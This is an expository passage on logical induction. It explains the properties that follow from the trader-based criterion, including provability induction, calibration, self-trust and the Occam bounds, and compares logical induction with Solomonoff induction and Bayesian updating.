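The logical induction criterion is defined only in terms of traders and their profits, but many properties of good reasoning follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues listed such properties from earlier work on logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient Dutch books, and found that ten others followed.

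The proofs work by contradiction. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could profit from the flaw forever at limited risk, which the criterion rules out. For brevity, this section describes most of the traders as switching abruptly between buying and holding back. The full proofs use continuous versions, whose orders grow gradually as a price crosses a threshold. If the axioms are consistent, the results hold for every logical inductor, whatever algorithm produces its prices.

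### Prices settle down

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling to 40 cents and rising to 60, a trader could gain 20 cents per cycle by buying a share at 40 and selling it at 60. A continuous version starts buying below 45 cents, buys up to a full share at 40, and starts selling above 55. It still gains at least 10 cents per cycle and never has more than 45 cents at risk.

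The proof depends on the limit of one share. Without it, a trader that bought on every cheap day might buy 10 shares before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third. It would profit on each batch, but its possible losses would grow without bound, so it would not exploit the market. Most of the other proofs need a similar limit.

The limiting prices of sentences obey the laws of probability. Theorems converge to $1 and contradictions to $0, and if φ and ψ provably can't both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of theirs. Suppose instead that the prices settled at 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 75 cents for "φ or ψ". Every day, a trader could sell a share of "φ or ψ" and buy one share each of φ and ψ, gaining 5 cents because the payouts cancel in every plausible world.

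This trader must wait until the proof has appeared and the prices have almost settled, and perhaps nobody knows when that is. The argument requires only that such a day exists, because if it does, some trader has that day's number written into its program.

Haim Gaifman first formalised this kind of coherence in 1964. It means that the limiting prices form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of assigning true or false to every sentence in the language. A logical inductor with infinite time to think would therefore be an ordinary Bayesian about the questions the axioms leave open.

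Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement on its own, and having good prices before the proofs arrive is harder. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can eventually get every theorem right by giving all sentences probability 0 and changing a sentence's probability to 1 when its proof turns up. Abram Demski had also published a computable method with fully coherent limits in 2012.

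### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

A sequence of sentences is efficiently computable if some program writes down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, however hard that sentence is to prove or disprove. If every sentence in such a sequence is a theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to $1. If every sentence is disprovable, the price tends to $0. This result is called provability induction.

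Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. Let the nth sentence be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each sentence is short, and the record of running the program on input n proves it. If the runs are so long that the nth proof appears only on day 2^n, the 50th proof takes about three trillion years to appear. Yet for every n past some point, the market prices the nth sentence above 95 cents on day n, long before its proof appears.

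If the prices of these provable sentences didn't approach $1, a trader could buy a share whenever the day's sentence cost less than 95 cents, wait for the proof, gain at least 5 cents, and repeat. It would hold only one unsettled share at a time and never risk more than 95 cents. If cheap sentences kept appearing, its gains would have no limit. The same argument works for any threshold below $1.

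The trader also has to detect that a proof has arrived, even if the deductive process is slow to run, so each day it spends a limited number of steps checking whether the proof had appeared by some earlier day. It may detect the proof very late, but the criterion doesn't penalise delay. A gain of 5 cents in three trillion years counts as much as a gain of 5 cents tomorrow. The theorem is so general because delay doesn't matter, but for the same reason it implies little about ordinary spans of time.

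Matching the nth sentence with the nth day is only a convention. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences form two efficiently computable sequences, so the market eventually prices at least two new sentences near $1 each day. By the same reasoning, for large enough n, it prices sentence number n² near $1 by day n.

If the limiting prices of a sequence of sentences follow an efficiently computable pattern, the market also keeps the price of the nth sentence close to that pattern from day n onwards, with an error that shrinks as n grows.

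A related theorem covers temporary price rises. Suppose the price of the nth sentence in a sequence reaches 70 cents on some day after day n, even if it falls again afterwards. Then, for large n, its price on day n must already be at least about 70 cents. Otherwise, a trader could buy it for, say, 60 cents on day n and sell it for 70 later.

These results also apply to the halting problem. If an efficient method lists programs that halt, the market learns to expect each of them to halt, however long they take. Programs that run forever are harder, since the axioms may not prove that they do. But if an efficient method lists such programs, the market still learns to expect that the nth won't halt within f(n) steps, for any computable function f. Running the program for f(n) steps would disprove the claim that it halts by then, so provability induction applies.

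### Questions too hard to answer in time

Many sequences contain both true and false sentences, with no quick way to tell them apart. In one such sequence, the nth sentence is "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) is Ackermann's function. This function has the values 3, 7 and 61, and its next value has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The later sentences are easy to write down, and a finite calculation would settle each one, but no known method could do so in a reasonable time. A sensible reasoner would give each of them a probability of about 10%.

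If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10%, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. Pseudorandom here means that in every infinite subsequence an efficient rule can select, 10% of the sentences are true in the long run. The rule may use the market's own prices, as long as it depends on them continuously. Once the digit has been computed, the price moves to zero or $1.

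Suppose the price repeatedly fell to 8 cents. A trader could buy on those days, and because one purchase in ten would pay $1, it would gain at least 2 cents a share on average. If the price repeatedly rose to 12 cents, the trader could sell instead. As before, the trader limits its unsettled holdings to one share. Provability induction is the special case in which the frequency is 100%.

The 10% figure assumes that these digits of π have no regularity an efficient trader could use. Nobody has proved this, or even that a tenth of all π's digits are 7s. If there were such a regularity, the market would have to reflect it.

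### Does provability induction demand too much?

One recent objection is that provability induction sets an unreasonable standard for a limited reasoner, because it also covers sequences without a pattern. The binary digits of π, for example, look random, so a sensible reasoner would give each digit a probability of 1/2 of being 1 until it had calculated that digit. But a logical inductor must, in the long run, have the right value for the nth digit by day n.

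The sequence "the nth binary digit of π is 1" is quick to write down, but many of its sentences are false, so provability induction doesn't apply to it. The theorem applies only to a corrected sequence, in which each sentence states the correct digit. A program must work out the nth digit before it can write down the nth sentence of the corrected sequence.

For π, this takes time polynomial in n, so the corrected sequence is efficiently computable. The objection is therefore right that the market must learn these digits, but this is a reasonable demand because a reasoner with polynomial time on day n can calculate the digit. The pattern in the digits is the short, fast program that produces them, even though they look random.

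No known program can write the corrected sequence for digit number A(n) in polynomial time. If none exists, provability induction doesn't apply. If the digits are also pseudorandom, the market's probability for each binary digit converges to 1/2, the value recommended in the objection.

Only efficiently computable traders count, and such a trader can't buy the correct sentence on day n if it can't yet work out which sentence is correct. The more general claim that, for any computable sequence, some trader could profit from the market's errors about it is therefore mistaken.

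A weaker complaint still holds, which is that a logical inductor must eventually match every polynomial-time method, and no physical reasoner could come close to doing this. Some of these methods take n^100 steps, which is already 10^100 steps on day 10. One suggested remedy, requiring resistance only to traders with short programs, would not help with π, because a short program can compute its digits. Limiting running time more tightly, as in the "dumber" inductors that use only linear-time or quadratic-time traders, would at least exclude methods as slow as n^100.

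### Calibration and bias

A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. Logical inductors have a version of this property. Suppose the axioms can prove or disprove every sentence in a sequence, and on infinitely many days n the inductor gives the nth sentence a probability between 79% and 81%. If the proportion of true sentences among those given such probabilities converges, it converges to a value in that range. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often.

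A reasoner can fake perfect calibration by giving a probability of 80% to four claims it knows to be true and one it knows to be false. Anyone who could tell the claims apart could then make money by betting against it. A better standard is unbiasedness, which requires that no efficient selection rule can find sentences whose probabilities are too high or too low on average.

Logical inductors meet this standard if feedback comes in time. For example, if a rule selects the sentences for days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a program can work out each answer before the next selected day, the average difference between price and truth value on those sentences tends to zero.

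If the selected sentences were underpriced by an average of 5 cents infinitely often, a trader could start with $1 and buy 0.02 shares of each one for every dollar it has at the time. It can never lose more than its first dollar. If the average underpricing is 5 cents over the first 10,000 sentences, it will have at least $400 by then. The trader needs timely feedback because the size of each bet depends on how its earlier bets turned out.

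Without such feedback, even good probabilities can look badly calibrated. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is assigned a different digit of π, too remote to calculate, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But whenever a block ends, it contains more than 90% of all the sentences so far, so the proportion of true sentences is either above 90% or below 10%.

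The proportion of true sentences never settles here, so the sequence isn't pseudorandom in the earlier sense. A stronger theorem covers this case by considering only selection rules that limit the total weight they place on sentences arriving while an answer is pending. A whole block then counts about as much as a single sentence. If the digits are unpredictable in this sense, the market's prices approach 50 cents.

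### Sentences that constrain one another

On input n, the program above outputs 0, 1 or 2. Exactly one of the three corresponding claims is true, and the sum of their prices on day n tends to $1. Provability induction doesn't predict which claim is true, and the individual prices may shift as the market finds evidence for one or another.

Suppose the three prices kept adding up to 94 cents, say 30, 30 and 34. A trader could buy one share of each, and exactly one of them would pay $1 when the program finished. The trader would gain 6 cents whatever the output. If the prices kept adding up to $1.06, the trader could sell one share of each instead.

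The result extends to any linear inequality between truth values, as long as an efficient program can write down the series of inequalities. If one program outputs 0 whenever a second prints an error, then "the first program outputs 0" must eventually cost at least about as much as "the second program prints an error". If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices must eventually sum to about $3, though they may not indicate which three are true.

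These theorems provide some of the approximate coherence that Ian Hacking's relaxed rules left unspecified, but they guarantee it only eventually. For example, a person can see at once that a program won't output both 0 and 1 on input 7, but a logical inductor may price the claim that it outputs 0 and the claim that it outputs 1 at $1 each on day 7, and correct the mistake only much later.

### Beliefs about its own prices

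A logical inductor is computable, so the language of arithmetic can describe it. Its market therefore includes sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of φ on day 100 is between 60 and 70 cents".

A logical inductor learns to price sentences about its own current prices correctly. Suppose φ costs 65 cents on day n, while a share in "φ costs between 60 and 70 cents on day n" is cheap. A trader can see the price of φ and buy the share, which will be worth $1 once the deductive process confirms the day's prices. If this kept happening, the trader would exploit the market, so the share's price must tend to $1 in such cases. If φ costs 75 cents instead, the share's price must tend to zero.

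The theorem leaves out a small margin around 60 and 70 cents, because continuous traders can't react to an arbitrarily small difference in price. The margin can shrink as the days pass.

Sentences can also refer to their own prices. The earlier sentence χ, for example, is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents. Suppose there is a new χ for each day, with a threshold of 80 cents instead. Traders could profit on any day when the price was clearly above or below 80 cents, so the price must converge to that threshold. The same holds for any threshold strictly between zero and $1.

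Each χ still has a definite truth value, which anyone can find by calculating the day's price precisely enough. But the price is so close to 80 cents that no continuous trader can profit from knowing which side it is on. The calibration results imply that the proportion of true χs comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

A person could be in the same position. Suppose that at 10 o'clock tomorrow a perfect brain scanner will measure your confidence in this claim: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, my confidence in this claim will be below 80%." If you become confident in the claim, it becomes false, and if you come to doubt it, it becomes true. Your confidence could only hover near 80%, and you would be unsure whether the scanner would find it above or below that level.

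### Expecting to change one's mind

A Bayesian's present probability for a claim should equal the average of her possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, if a detective is certain that the evidence she finds tomorrow will convince her that the butler did it, she should believe it today.

Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition, even though their prices change through computation as well as observation. The condition uses the market's expected value for an unknown number X between 0 and 1. On day n, this is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". For example, if the prices on day 10 reflected certainty that X is 0.65, the first seven sentences would cost $1 and the other three $0, giving an expected value of 0.7. The rounding error shrinks as n grows.

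Let X be the price a sentence φ will have on a later day. As n grows, the difference between φ's price on day n and the market's expected value for X that day tends to zero. The sentence φ can change each day, provided the sequence of sentences is efficiently computable.

Suppose φ costs 40 cents today and the market expects it to cost 60 cents on a later day. A trader buys φ for 40 cents and sells, for 60 cents, a bundle of shares that will pay out the later price. On the later day, the trader sells φ at the new price, which covers what it owes on the bundle. It keeps 20 cents whether the price has risen or fallen. So an unexploitable market can't keep expecting its prices to rise or to fall, although it may expect them to change.

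### Trusting its later self

A reasoner trusts its future judgement if it accepts the claim "If I come to think that a sentence φ is at least 95% likely, then it is." Logical inductors learn to assign probabilities consistent with this claim, even if φ seems improbable today.

Let L be the event that φ will cost more than 95 cents on a certain later day, and suppose L costs 10 cents today. Self-trust requires "φ and L" to cost at least 9.5 cents. If it costs 8 cents, a trader can buy one share of "φ and L" and sell 0.95 shares of L for 9.5 cents. On the later day, if L has happened, the trader sells one share of φ for, say, 97 cents.

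| | If L happens | If L doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Net receipts today | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Sale of φ on the later day | 97 cents | 0 |
| Payment owed on L | −95 cents | 0 |
| Total gain | 3.5 cents | 1.5 cents |

If L happens, "φ and L" is worth the same as φ, so the share bought today covers the share sold later. The trader gains either way and doesn't need to know whether φ is true.

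The exact theorem replaces L with a quantity that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes 95 cents, partly because a version with a sharp cut-off would be false. Suppose φ is true exactly when its price on the later day is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the market gives "φ and a later price of at least 50 cents" a probability near zero. With a sharp cut-off, self-trust would require that probability to be at least half the price of "a later price of at least 50 cents". The gradual version avoids this contradiction because its quantity is close to 0 when the later price is just above 50 cents. A logical inductor can therefore trust its later prices in general and still disagree with them about a paradoxical sentence like φ.

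### Why proof alone can't provide this trust

Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Martin Löb strengthened this result in 1955 by showing that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", then it also proves φ. So if Goldbach's conjecture has no proof in Peano arithmetic, the theory can't prove that the conjecture is true if it has a proof. A reasoner that accepts only what it can prove therefore can't adopt a general policy of trusting its later proofs.

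Logical inductors avoid Löb's obstacle because their trust in their future beliefs concerns probabilities and is only approximate, with an error that shrinks over time. A logical inductor that assigns Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 60% can treat a later probability of 95% as good evidence for the conjecture without having to assign it 95% today.

The market is still subject to the limits set by Gödel's theorem. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is independent of its axioms, and its price converges to a value strictly between zero and $1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1. A program could check every possible proof up to that length, so each of these sentences has a proof and provability induction applies.

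The same holds for any other consistent theory with a listable set of axioms, including the much stronger set theory ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until it saw a contradiction would do equally well here, but it would trust an inconsistent theory until the contradiction appeared. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to distrust the nth theory by day n, even if the theory's shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

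Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors place "strong trust in their own reasoning process". The trust is strong in that it covers every efficiently computable sequence of sentences, but a logical inductor may still expect its later prices to be nonsense on any particular day.

### No promises about any particular day

If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if all its prices for the first million days were changed to zero. A trader places only finitely many orders on those days, so the change affects its total by a finite amount, which can't make a limited gain unlimited.

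No finite record of prices can show whether a market is a logical inductor. All the theorems about prices on day n have the form "for every margin of error, there is a day after which the error stays within that margin", without specifying the day. For the price of a single theorem, no program can compute a safe waiting time in general, because the halting problem is undecidable.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm limits each trader's winnings, but the limits are too high to give useful rates. Suppose the trader that buys underpriced theorems is number 100 on the algorithm's list and has a budget of $1. Its worth can't exceed 3 × 2^101 dollars. If each purchase earns 5 cents, the trader can make about 1.5 × 10^32 purchases before the underpricing must stop.

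Even this number doesn't limit the market's errors. The trader holds only one unsettled share at a time, so while the trader waits for a proof, the market can misprice any number of other theorems without losing money to it. The longer a proof takes to arrive, the longer these errors can continue.

The theorems also give little insight into how the market arrives at each day's prices. A proof by contradiction shows that bad prices can't last, but not which inference corrects them. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm's way of updating its beliefs is "not very transparent", and they leave open whether a more principled account is possible.

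### Universal claims and their instances

Logical inductors lack a natural-seeming property proposed by Gaifman, that a reasoner's probability for a true universal claim should approach 1 as it checks more and more instances. For example, computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for a huge range of even numbers. If the conjecture is true, one might think that a reasoner able to check every case should eventually become certain of it.

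Logicians call such a claim a Π1 sentence. It has the form "for every x, …", and a finite calculation can check each case. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …". The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) is a Π2 sentence, because it means that for every number x there is a pair of twin primes larger than x.

At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that Gaifman's condition has a serious drawback for a computable reasoner. If the reasoner's probabilities converge to 1 on every true Π1 sentence and meet some further conditions, described in the abstract MIRI published as "plausible coherence properties", then the reasoner must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the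 result.

A simplified argument that ignores sentence length shows where the conflict comes from. If a Π2 sentence is false, then some particular x has no suitable y. This fact is a true Π1 sentence, so the reasoner ends up giving it probability 1. Since it contradicts the Π2 sentence, the probability of the Π2 sentence must go to zero.

Now suppose that every true Π2 sentence ended with a probability of at least 1%. A program could follow the reasoner's estimates and guess "true" whenever the estimate was above 0.5%. Its guesses would eventually settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence, that is, for every claim that all the searches in an infinite series succeed. No program can do this. So some true Π2 sentences must end below 1%, and the same argument works for any other threshold above zero.

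Any computable reasoner faces this conflict, however it arrives at its probabilities. A logical inductor violates Gaifman's condition, which allows it to be computable and coherent in the limit while its price for any sentence the axioms leave open converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of the claim that a given proof does not yield a contradiction converges to $1 for every possible proof, but the price of the general claim of consistency converges to something below $1.

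The reason for this caution is that the axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Checking ordinary numbers can't rule out a counterexample among the extra ones, and the deductive process never proves that the extra ones don't exist. The missing certainty hardly matters for a decision that depends only on ordinary numbers up to some limit. If a Π1 sentence is true, then for any computable function f, the market's day-n probability that there is no counterexample below f(n) approaches 1 as n grows.

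## Comparing the two settings

Both theories compare a reasoner with a large class of rivals, and both allow a rival to outperform it by a limited amount. For example, the universal mixture M can have a higher total loss than a simple program, and a logical inductor can lose some money to a trader.

| | Solomonoff induction | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | Observations, one at a time in a fixed order | Theorems, in whatever order the proofs appear |
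| Assumption | The source is computable | The theory is consistent, and a program can list its axioms |
| Rivals | All lower semicomputable semimeasures | All polynomial-time traders |
| Guarantee | A finite limit on the expected total error | No rival gains without limit at limited risk |
| Computability | Forecasts are only limit-computable | Each day's prices are computable, but their limits are only limit-computable |

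Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes reliability (predicting nearly as well as someone who knows the source of the data) from optimality (predicting nearly as well as any other method). Solomonoff induction has versions of both. The logical induction criterion is a kind of optimality because it only compares the market with traders. But proofs eventually settle many of the bets, so the market also becomes reliable about theorems.

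### Sentences that no proof will settle

The formal link between the theories comes from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The limiting price of such a sentence is strictly between $0 and $1, a property called non-dogmatism.

The proof adapts the trader who bought an independent sentence while its price halved each day. The new trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, so it exploits any market where the price tends to zero. The same argument, applied to the sentence's negation, shows that the limiting price is below $1.

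On a particular day, the price may still be zero, but a logical inductor can recover from this mistake, unlike a Bayesian.

Non-dogmatism about single sentences doesn't guarantee positive probability for a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC set theory. Suppose the market's own axioms don't involve sets, and it treats the axioms of ZFC like independent coin tosses. The probability that the first n all hold would then be 2^(−n), which tends to zero. A stronger theorem, uniform non-dogmatism, rules this out. If a program can list sentences that are consistent with one another and with the market's axioms, their limiting prices all stay above some fixed positive number. Applying this to the sentences "the first n axioms of ZFC hold" shows that the whole theory gets positive probability, if it is consistent.

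The proof uses a family of traders. Trader k buys at most k + 1 shares from the series, and only at prices below 1/(k + 1), so it never spends more than $1. If the limiting prices came arbitrarily close to zero, every trader k would buy all k + 1 shares. Those shares would all pay out in some plausible world, giving the trader a net gain of at least k dollars.

A combination of traders in the family exploits the market, even though no single member does. One trader can copy half of trader 2's orders, a quarter of trader 8's, an eighth of trader 24's, and so on. These parts can gain $1, $2, $3 and so on, so the total gain has no limit, while the total risk is at most $1.

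A similar trader shows that simple sentences can't become too cheap. For every sentence φ that the axioms don't disprove, the limiting price satisfies

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−K(φ)),

where C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. If the axioms don't prove φ, its limiting price is also at most 1 − C · 2^(−K(φ)). These inequalities are the Occam bounds. The trader behind them spends at most 2^(−K(φ)) dollars on each sentence φ, and these amounts sum to at most $1.

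A sentence with a 30-bit description must therefore have a limiting price of at least C divided by about a billion. The theorem doesn't give the value of C, which depends on the choice of universal machine. The bounds only set minimum prices, and a complicated sentence can have a price far above its minimum, so simple sentences aren't necessarily more probable than complicated ones.

### Predicting observations with prices

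A logical inductor can also predict observations. We can add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, with no axioms about them, where bₙ stands for "the nth observation is a 1". The limiting price of "b₁ and not b₂ and b₃" is then the probability that the sequence begins with 101. Limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so they determine a sequence predictor.

This predictor dominates the universal mixture. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some positive constant C,

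P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x)

for every string x. The Occam bounds alone don't imply this. A program that prints a typical record of n coin tosses and halts has to specify where the record ends, so 2^(−K(x)) is smaller than M(x) by a factor of about 2^(K(n)). No constant makes up for that factor at every length.

The proof uses M to value the shares. M is lower semicomputable, so a trader can use estimates of M(x) that only rise towards the true value. Suppose the trader buys the sentence for x whenever its price is below a twentieth of the current estimate. Every 50 cents then buys shares whose average payout, under M's probabilities, is above $10. An average can't exceed the best case, so the shares pay that much on some sequence of observations. The axioms don't constrain the observations, so that sequence always remains plausible. If the limiting prices didn't dominate M, traders using smaller and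 smaller fractions of the estimate could all succeed, and a combination of them would exploit the market.

Solomonoff's error bound also holds for a logical inductor's limiting prices, because the proof of the bound uses only dominance, which the domination theorem establishes for those prices. When the data come from a computable source μ, the expected sum of squared errors is at most (K(μ) ln 2 + ln(1/C))/2, where C is the constant in the domination theorem.

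### Why M can't do the same for arithmetic

The limiting prices dominate M, but not vice versa. Once the sentences of Peano arithmetic are numbered, a counterexample is the set of bit sequences that have a 1 at the number of every theorem and a 0 at the number of every disprovable sentence. The other bits can be anything. Uniform non-dogmatism implies that the limiting prices give this set positive probability, whereas M gives it probability zero.

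Suppose M gave the correct sequences a total probability of 10%. The total probability of their beginnings falls towards 10% as the beginnings get longer. At some length it is at most 12%, and a program can contain the finite list of beginnings of that length. To label a sentence, the program refines its estimates of M until it has found 8% among the continuations of these beginnings, then picks the label that has most of this 8%. If a theorem or a disprovable sentence got the wrong label, at least 4% would belong to incorrect sequences. That would leave at most 8% for the correct ones, contradicting the assumption that they have 10%. So the program would label every theorem 1 and every disprovable sentence 0.

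No program can label every sentence of arithmetic 1 or 0 so that those Peano arithmetic proves get 1 and those it disproves get 0. If one did, someone could write a second program, q, that computes the label of the sentence "q prints 0" and prints it. If the label is 1, then q prints 1, so Peano arithmetic disproves the sentence and the label should have been 0. If the label is 0, then q prints 0, so Peano arithmetic proves the sentence and the label should have been 1.

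This argument does not apply to the limiting prices, because no program can approximate them from below. An estimate of 8% might later fall, so a program could never verify that it had found enough probability to take a vote.

This result defeats an obvious shortcut to logical induction. In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) suggested treating the nth bit of a sequence as the truth value of the nth sentence, then conditioning M on each bit as its proof or disproof appears. The hope was that M would soon learn every computable pattern among the theorems. But the joint probability that M gives to the axioms of Peano arithmetic tends to zero as more of them are included. The probability of another sentence given those axioms is then a quotient of two numbers that both tend to zero, so it is not guaranteed to converge. It would converge if the joint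 probability had a positive limit.

Replying to cousin_it, Wei Dai described a short program that could gain most of the weight in the mixture. It searches all proofs up to a length of 10^100, prints the correct bit for every sentence it has proved or disproved, and prints a random bit for the rest. Its output agrees with every theorem that anyone could feed into M, but is only a random guess for sentences that need longer proofs.

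Vanessa Kosoy's reply led to the retraction. The known theorems show that a version of M learns to predict certain bits after seeing all the earlier ones. As far as Kosoy knew, nobody had shown that M gives two future bits the same probability when a computable rule makes them equal. cousin_it then found a simple mixture that fails to learn a true pattern. Half its weight is on "even-numbered bits are 0, the others are random", and half is on "odd-numbered bits are 0, the others are random". If every bit is 0, the two halves have equal weight again after every second bit, so the probability that all even-numbered bits are 0 keeps returning to 50%, even though every even-numbered bit so far has been 0.

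Abram Demski (2020) argues more generally, in *Radical Probabilism*, that Solomonoff's theory evaluates only the forecast made just before each observation. A theorem prover slightly faster than the one supplying the observations would do very well by this standard, even if it had no opinion about a conjecture until just before the proof appeared. Traders can bet on a conjecture long before its proof appears, so a logical inductor needs reasonable prices in the meantime. A logical inductor can also learn facts such as "either the first bit is 1 or the second is 0", which don't fit a stream of single observations.

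### Conditioning a logical inductor

Conditioning works for logical inductors. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at $1. If ψ is consistent with the axioms, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ as an extra axiom. The cap is needed because early prices can be incoherent, with "φ and ψ" priced higher than ψ. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the conditional price without the cap would be $12.

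The proof turns every bet at the conditional prices into a bet at the ordinary ones. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents, so the conditional price of φ given ψ is 60 cents. A trader can buy one share of "φ and ψ" and sell 0.6 shares of ψ, which costs nothing overall. If ψ is false, both kinds of share are worthless. If ψ is true, the result is the same as buying φ for 60 cents. Any trader who could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the ordinary ones.

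The theorem also covers an infinite sequence of conditions, if they are consistent with the axioms and an efficient program can list them. One can thus start with a logical inductor that has no axioms and condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic one by one. This succeeds where M fails because uniform non-dogmatism keeps the joint probability of the axioms above a fixed positive number, so the probabilities one divides by when conditioning don't approach zero.

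A single logical inductor can therefore handle both empirical and logical uncertainty. An engineer could use one that conditions on measured loads while it is still working out what her equations imply for the bridge. If the record of measurements is finite, it doesn't matter how they arose. But if the record grows forever, the theorem requires an efficient program that lists the observations, and no such program exists for a stream of coin tosses.

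### What a finite day lacks

Domination holds only for the limiting prices. Using them to predict would require running the market forever before each forecast. If one observation arrives each day, the forecast on day n comes from that day's prices, which may be far from their limits. Solomonoff's error bound does not carry over to any single day's prices.

A logical inductor's prices are computable, but it lacks the bound on errors that Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor M has. A better algorithm couldn't fully close this gap, since by Putnam's argument no computable predictor dominates every computable source.

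Some defenders of Solomonoff induction think a reasonable penalty for running time would preserve most of its results and make it more like a logical inductor. One reply is that people don't penalise scientific theories in this way. Quantum mechanics may take more than polynomial time to simulate on an ordinary computer, and physicists don't count this against it.

The domination theorem is another reason to doubt the comparison between logical induction and a speed prior. The theorem has no time penalty, so a logical inductor's limiting prices predict a slow computable source almost as well as M does, whereas a speed prior can lose all useful guarantees if the source is slow enough. A time penalty would make M computable, like a logical inductor, but the result would still be a Bayesian mixture.

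### Trading instead of Bayes' rule

In a Bayesian mixture, a hypothesis that predicts one part of the data well can gain enough weight to spoil the mixture's predictions of another part. Scott Garrabrant gives an example in the discussion of cousin_it's post. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 1, and the odd-numbered bits follow a rule that only one hypothesis, H, predicts correctly. Each odd-numbered bit doubles H's weight relative to a hypothesis that treats these bits as coin tosses. Once H has nearly all the weight, it can give the next even-numbered bit a 90% chance of being 0. The bit is 1, so H's relative weight falls to a tenth of what it was. But four more odd-numbered bits multiply that weight by 16, and H can then make the same mistake again, so the mixture never learns the simple pattern in the even-numbered bits.

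In a market, a trader can bet only on the even-numbered bits. Whenever H's influence pushes the price of "the next bit is 1" down to about 10 cents, this trader buys a share and gains about 90 cents. It loses nothing from H's success on the odd-numbered bits because it doesn't bet on them.

cousin_it objected that this is a complaint about Bayesian reasoning in general. Garrabrant agreed, but only for cases where the prior gives the real world probability zero. The rescaled version of M does learn such patterns, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved. Garrabrant attributes this to the richness of its set of hypotheses, rather than to the way Bayes' rule combines them. If H is a computable hypothesis, for example, the mixture also contains a corrected version that copies H on odd-numbered bits and always predicts 1 on the others.

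Prices can also change without a new observation, because the market has had more time to compute. Demski connects this with radical probabilism, a view developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Bayes' rule assumes that beliefs change only through observations, that an observation becomes certain once it is made, and that probabilities conditional on it stay the same. Jeffrey still required beliefs to obey the laws of probability at each moment, but he dropped these assumptions about how they change. For example, someone who glimpses a movement may become 40% sure that a person ducked behind a corner, without becoming certain of anything.

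A Dutch book argument seems to show that an agent who updates in any way other than Bayesian conditioning can be made to lose money. Demski replies that the bookie in this argument has to know in advance how the agent will update. People do have plans for some discoveries. They might decide, for example, that if they saw a UFO in the garden, they would assume they were hallucinating. But a mathematician shown a convincing proof of a result she considers false may have no idea what she will think until she has studied it. This Dutch book doesn't work against a reasoner who can't predict the results of its own thinking.

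A logical inductor doesn't follow Bayes' rule, but its prices must still converge, whereas Bayesian probabilities sometimes don't. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads with probability 1/3 or with probability 2/3, and starts with 50% on each. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. The number of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time, both hypotheses are back at 50%, and the next toss moves one to 67% and the other to 33%.

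The Bayesian could switch to a better prior, such as Laplace's rule, which predicts any coin with a fixed bias well. Demski's counterexample to this rule is a sequence of 5 heads, 25 tails, 125 heads and so on, where each run is five times as long as the last. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about 83% after the 125 heads and about 17% after the next 625 tails, and it keeps swinging like this forever. The sequence is computable, so M predicts it well. Demski accepts that M might have no such counterexamples, but suspects that any prior with a general guarantee of convergence would be either incomputable or very crude.

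Radical probabilism gives a reasoner less guidance than Bayes' rule about how to change its beliefs. It restricts the whole course of the reasoner's beliefs but puts few limits on any single change, and it doesn't explain what causes the changes. The logical induction algorithm provides one explanation, in which beliefs are market prices that move as traders gain and lose influence.

### Sources outside the hypothesis class

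Trading also helps when no hypothesis describes the source fully. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies the market method to streams of random observations. An incomplete model specifies some features of the source and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is a convex set of probability measures, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. In one such model, the only constraint is that the second bit in each pair copies the first. In another, each of three possible observations always has a probability of at least 10%, as with a faulty sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time, whatever it is measuring.

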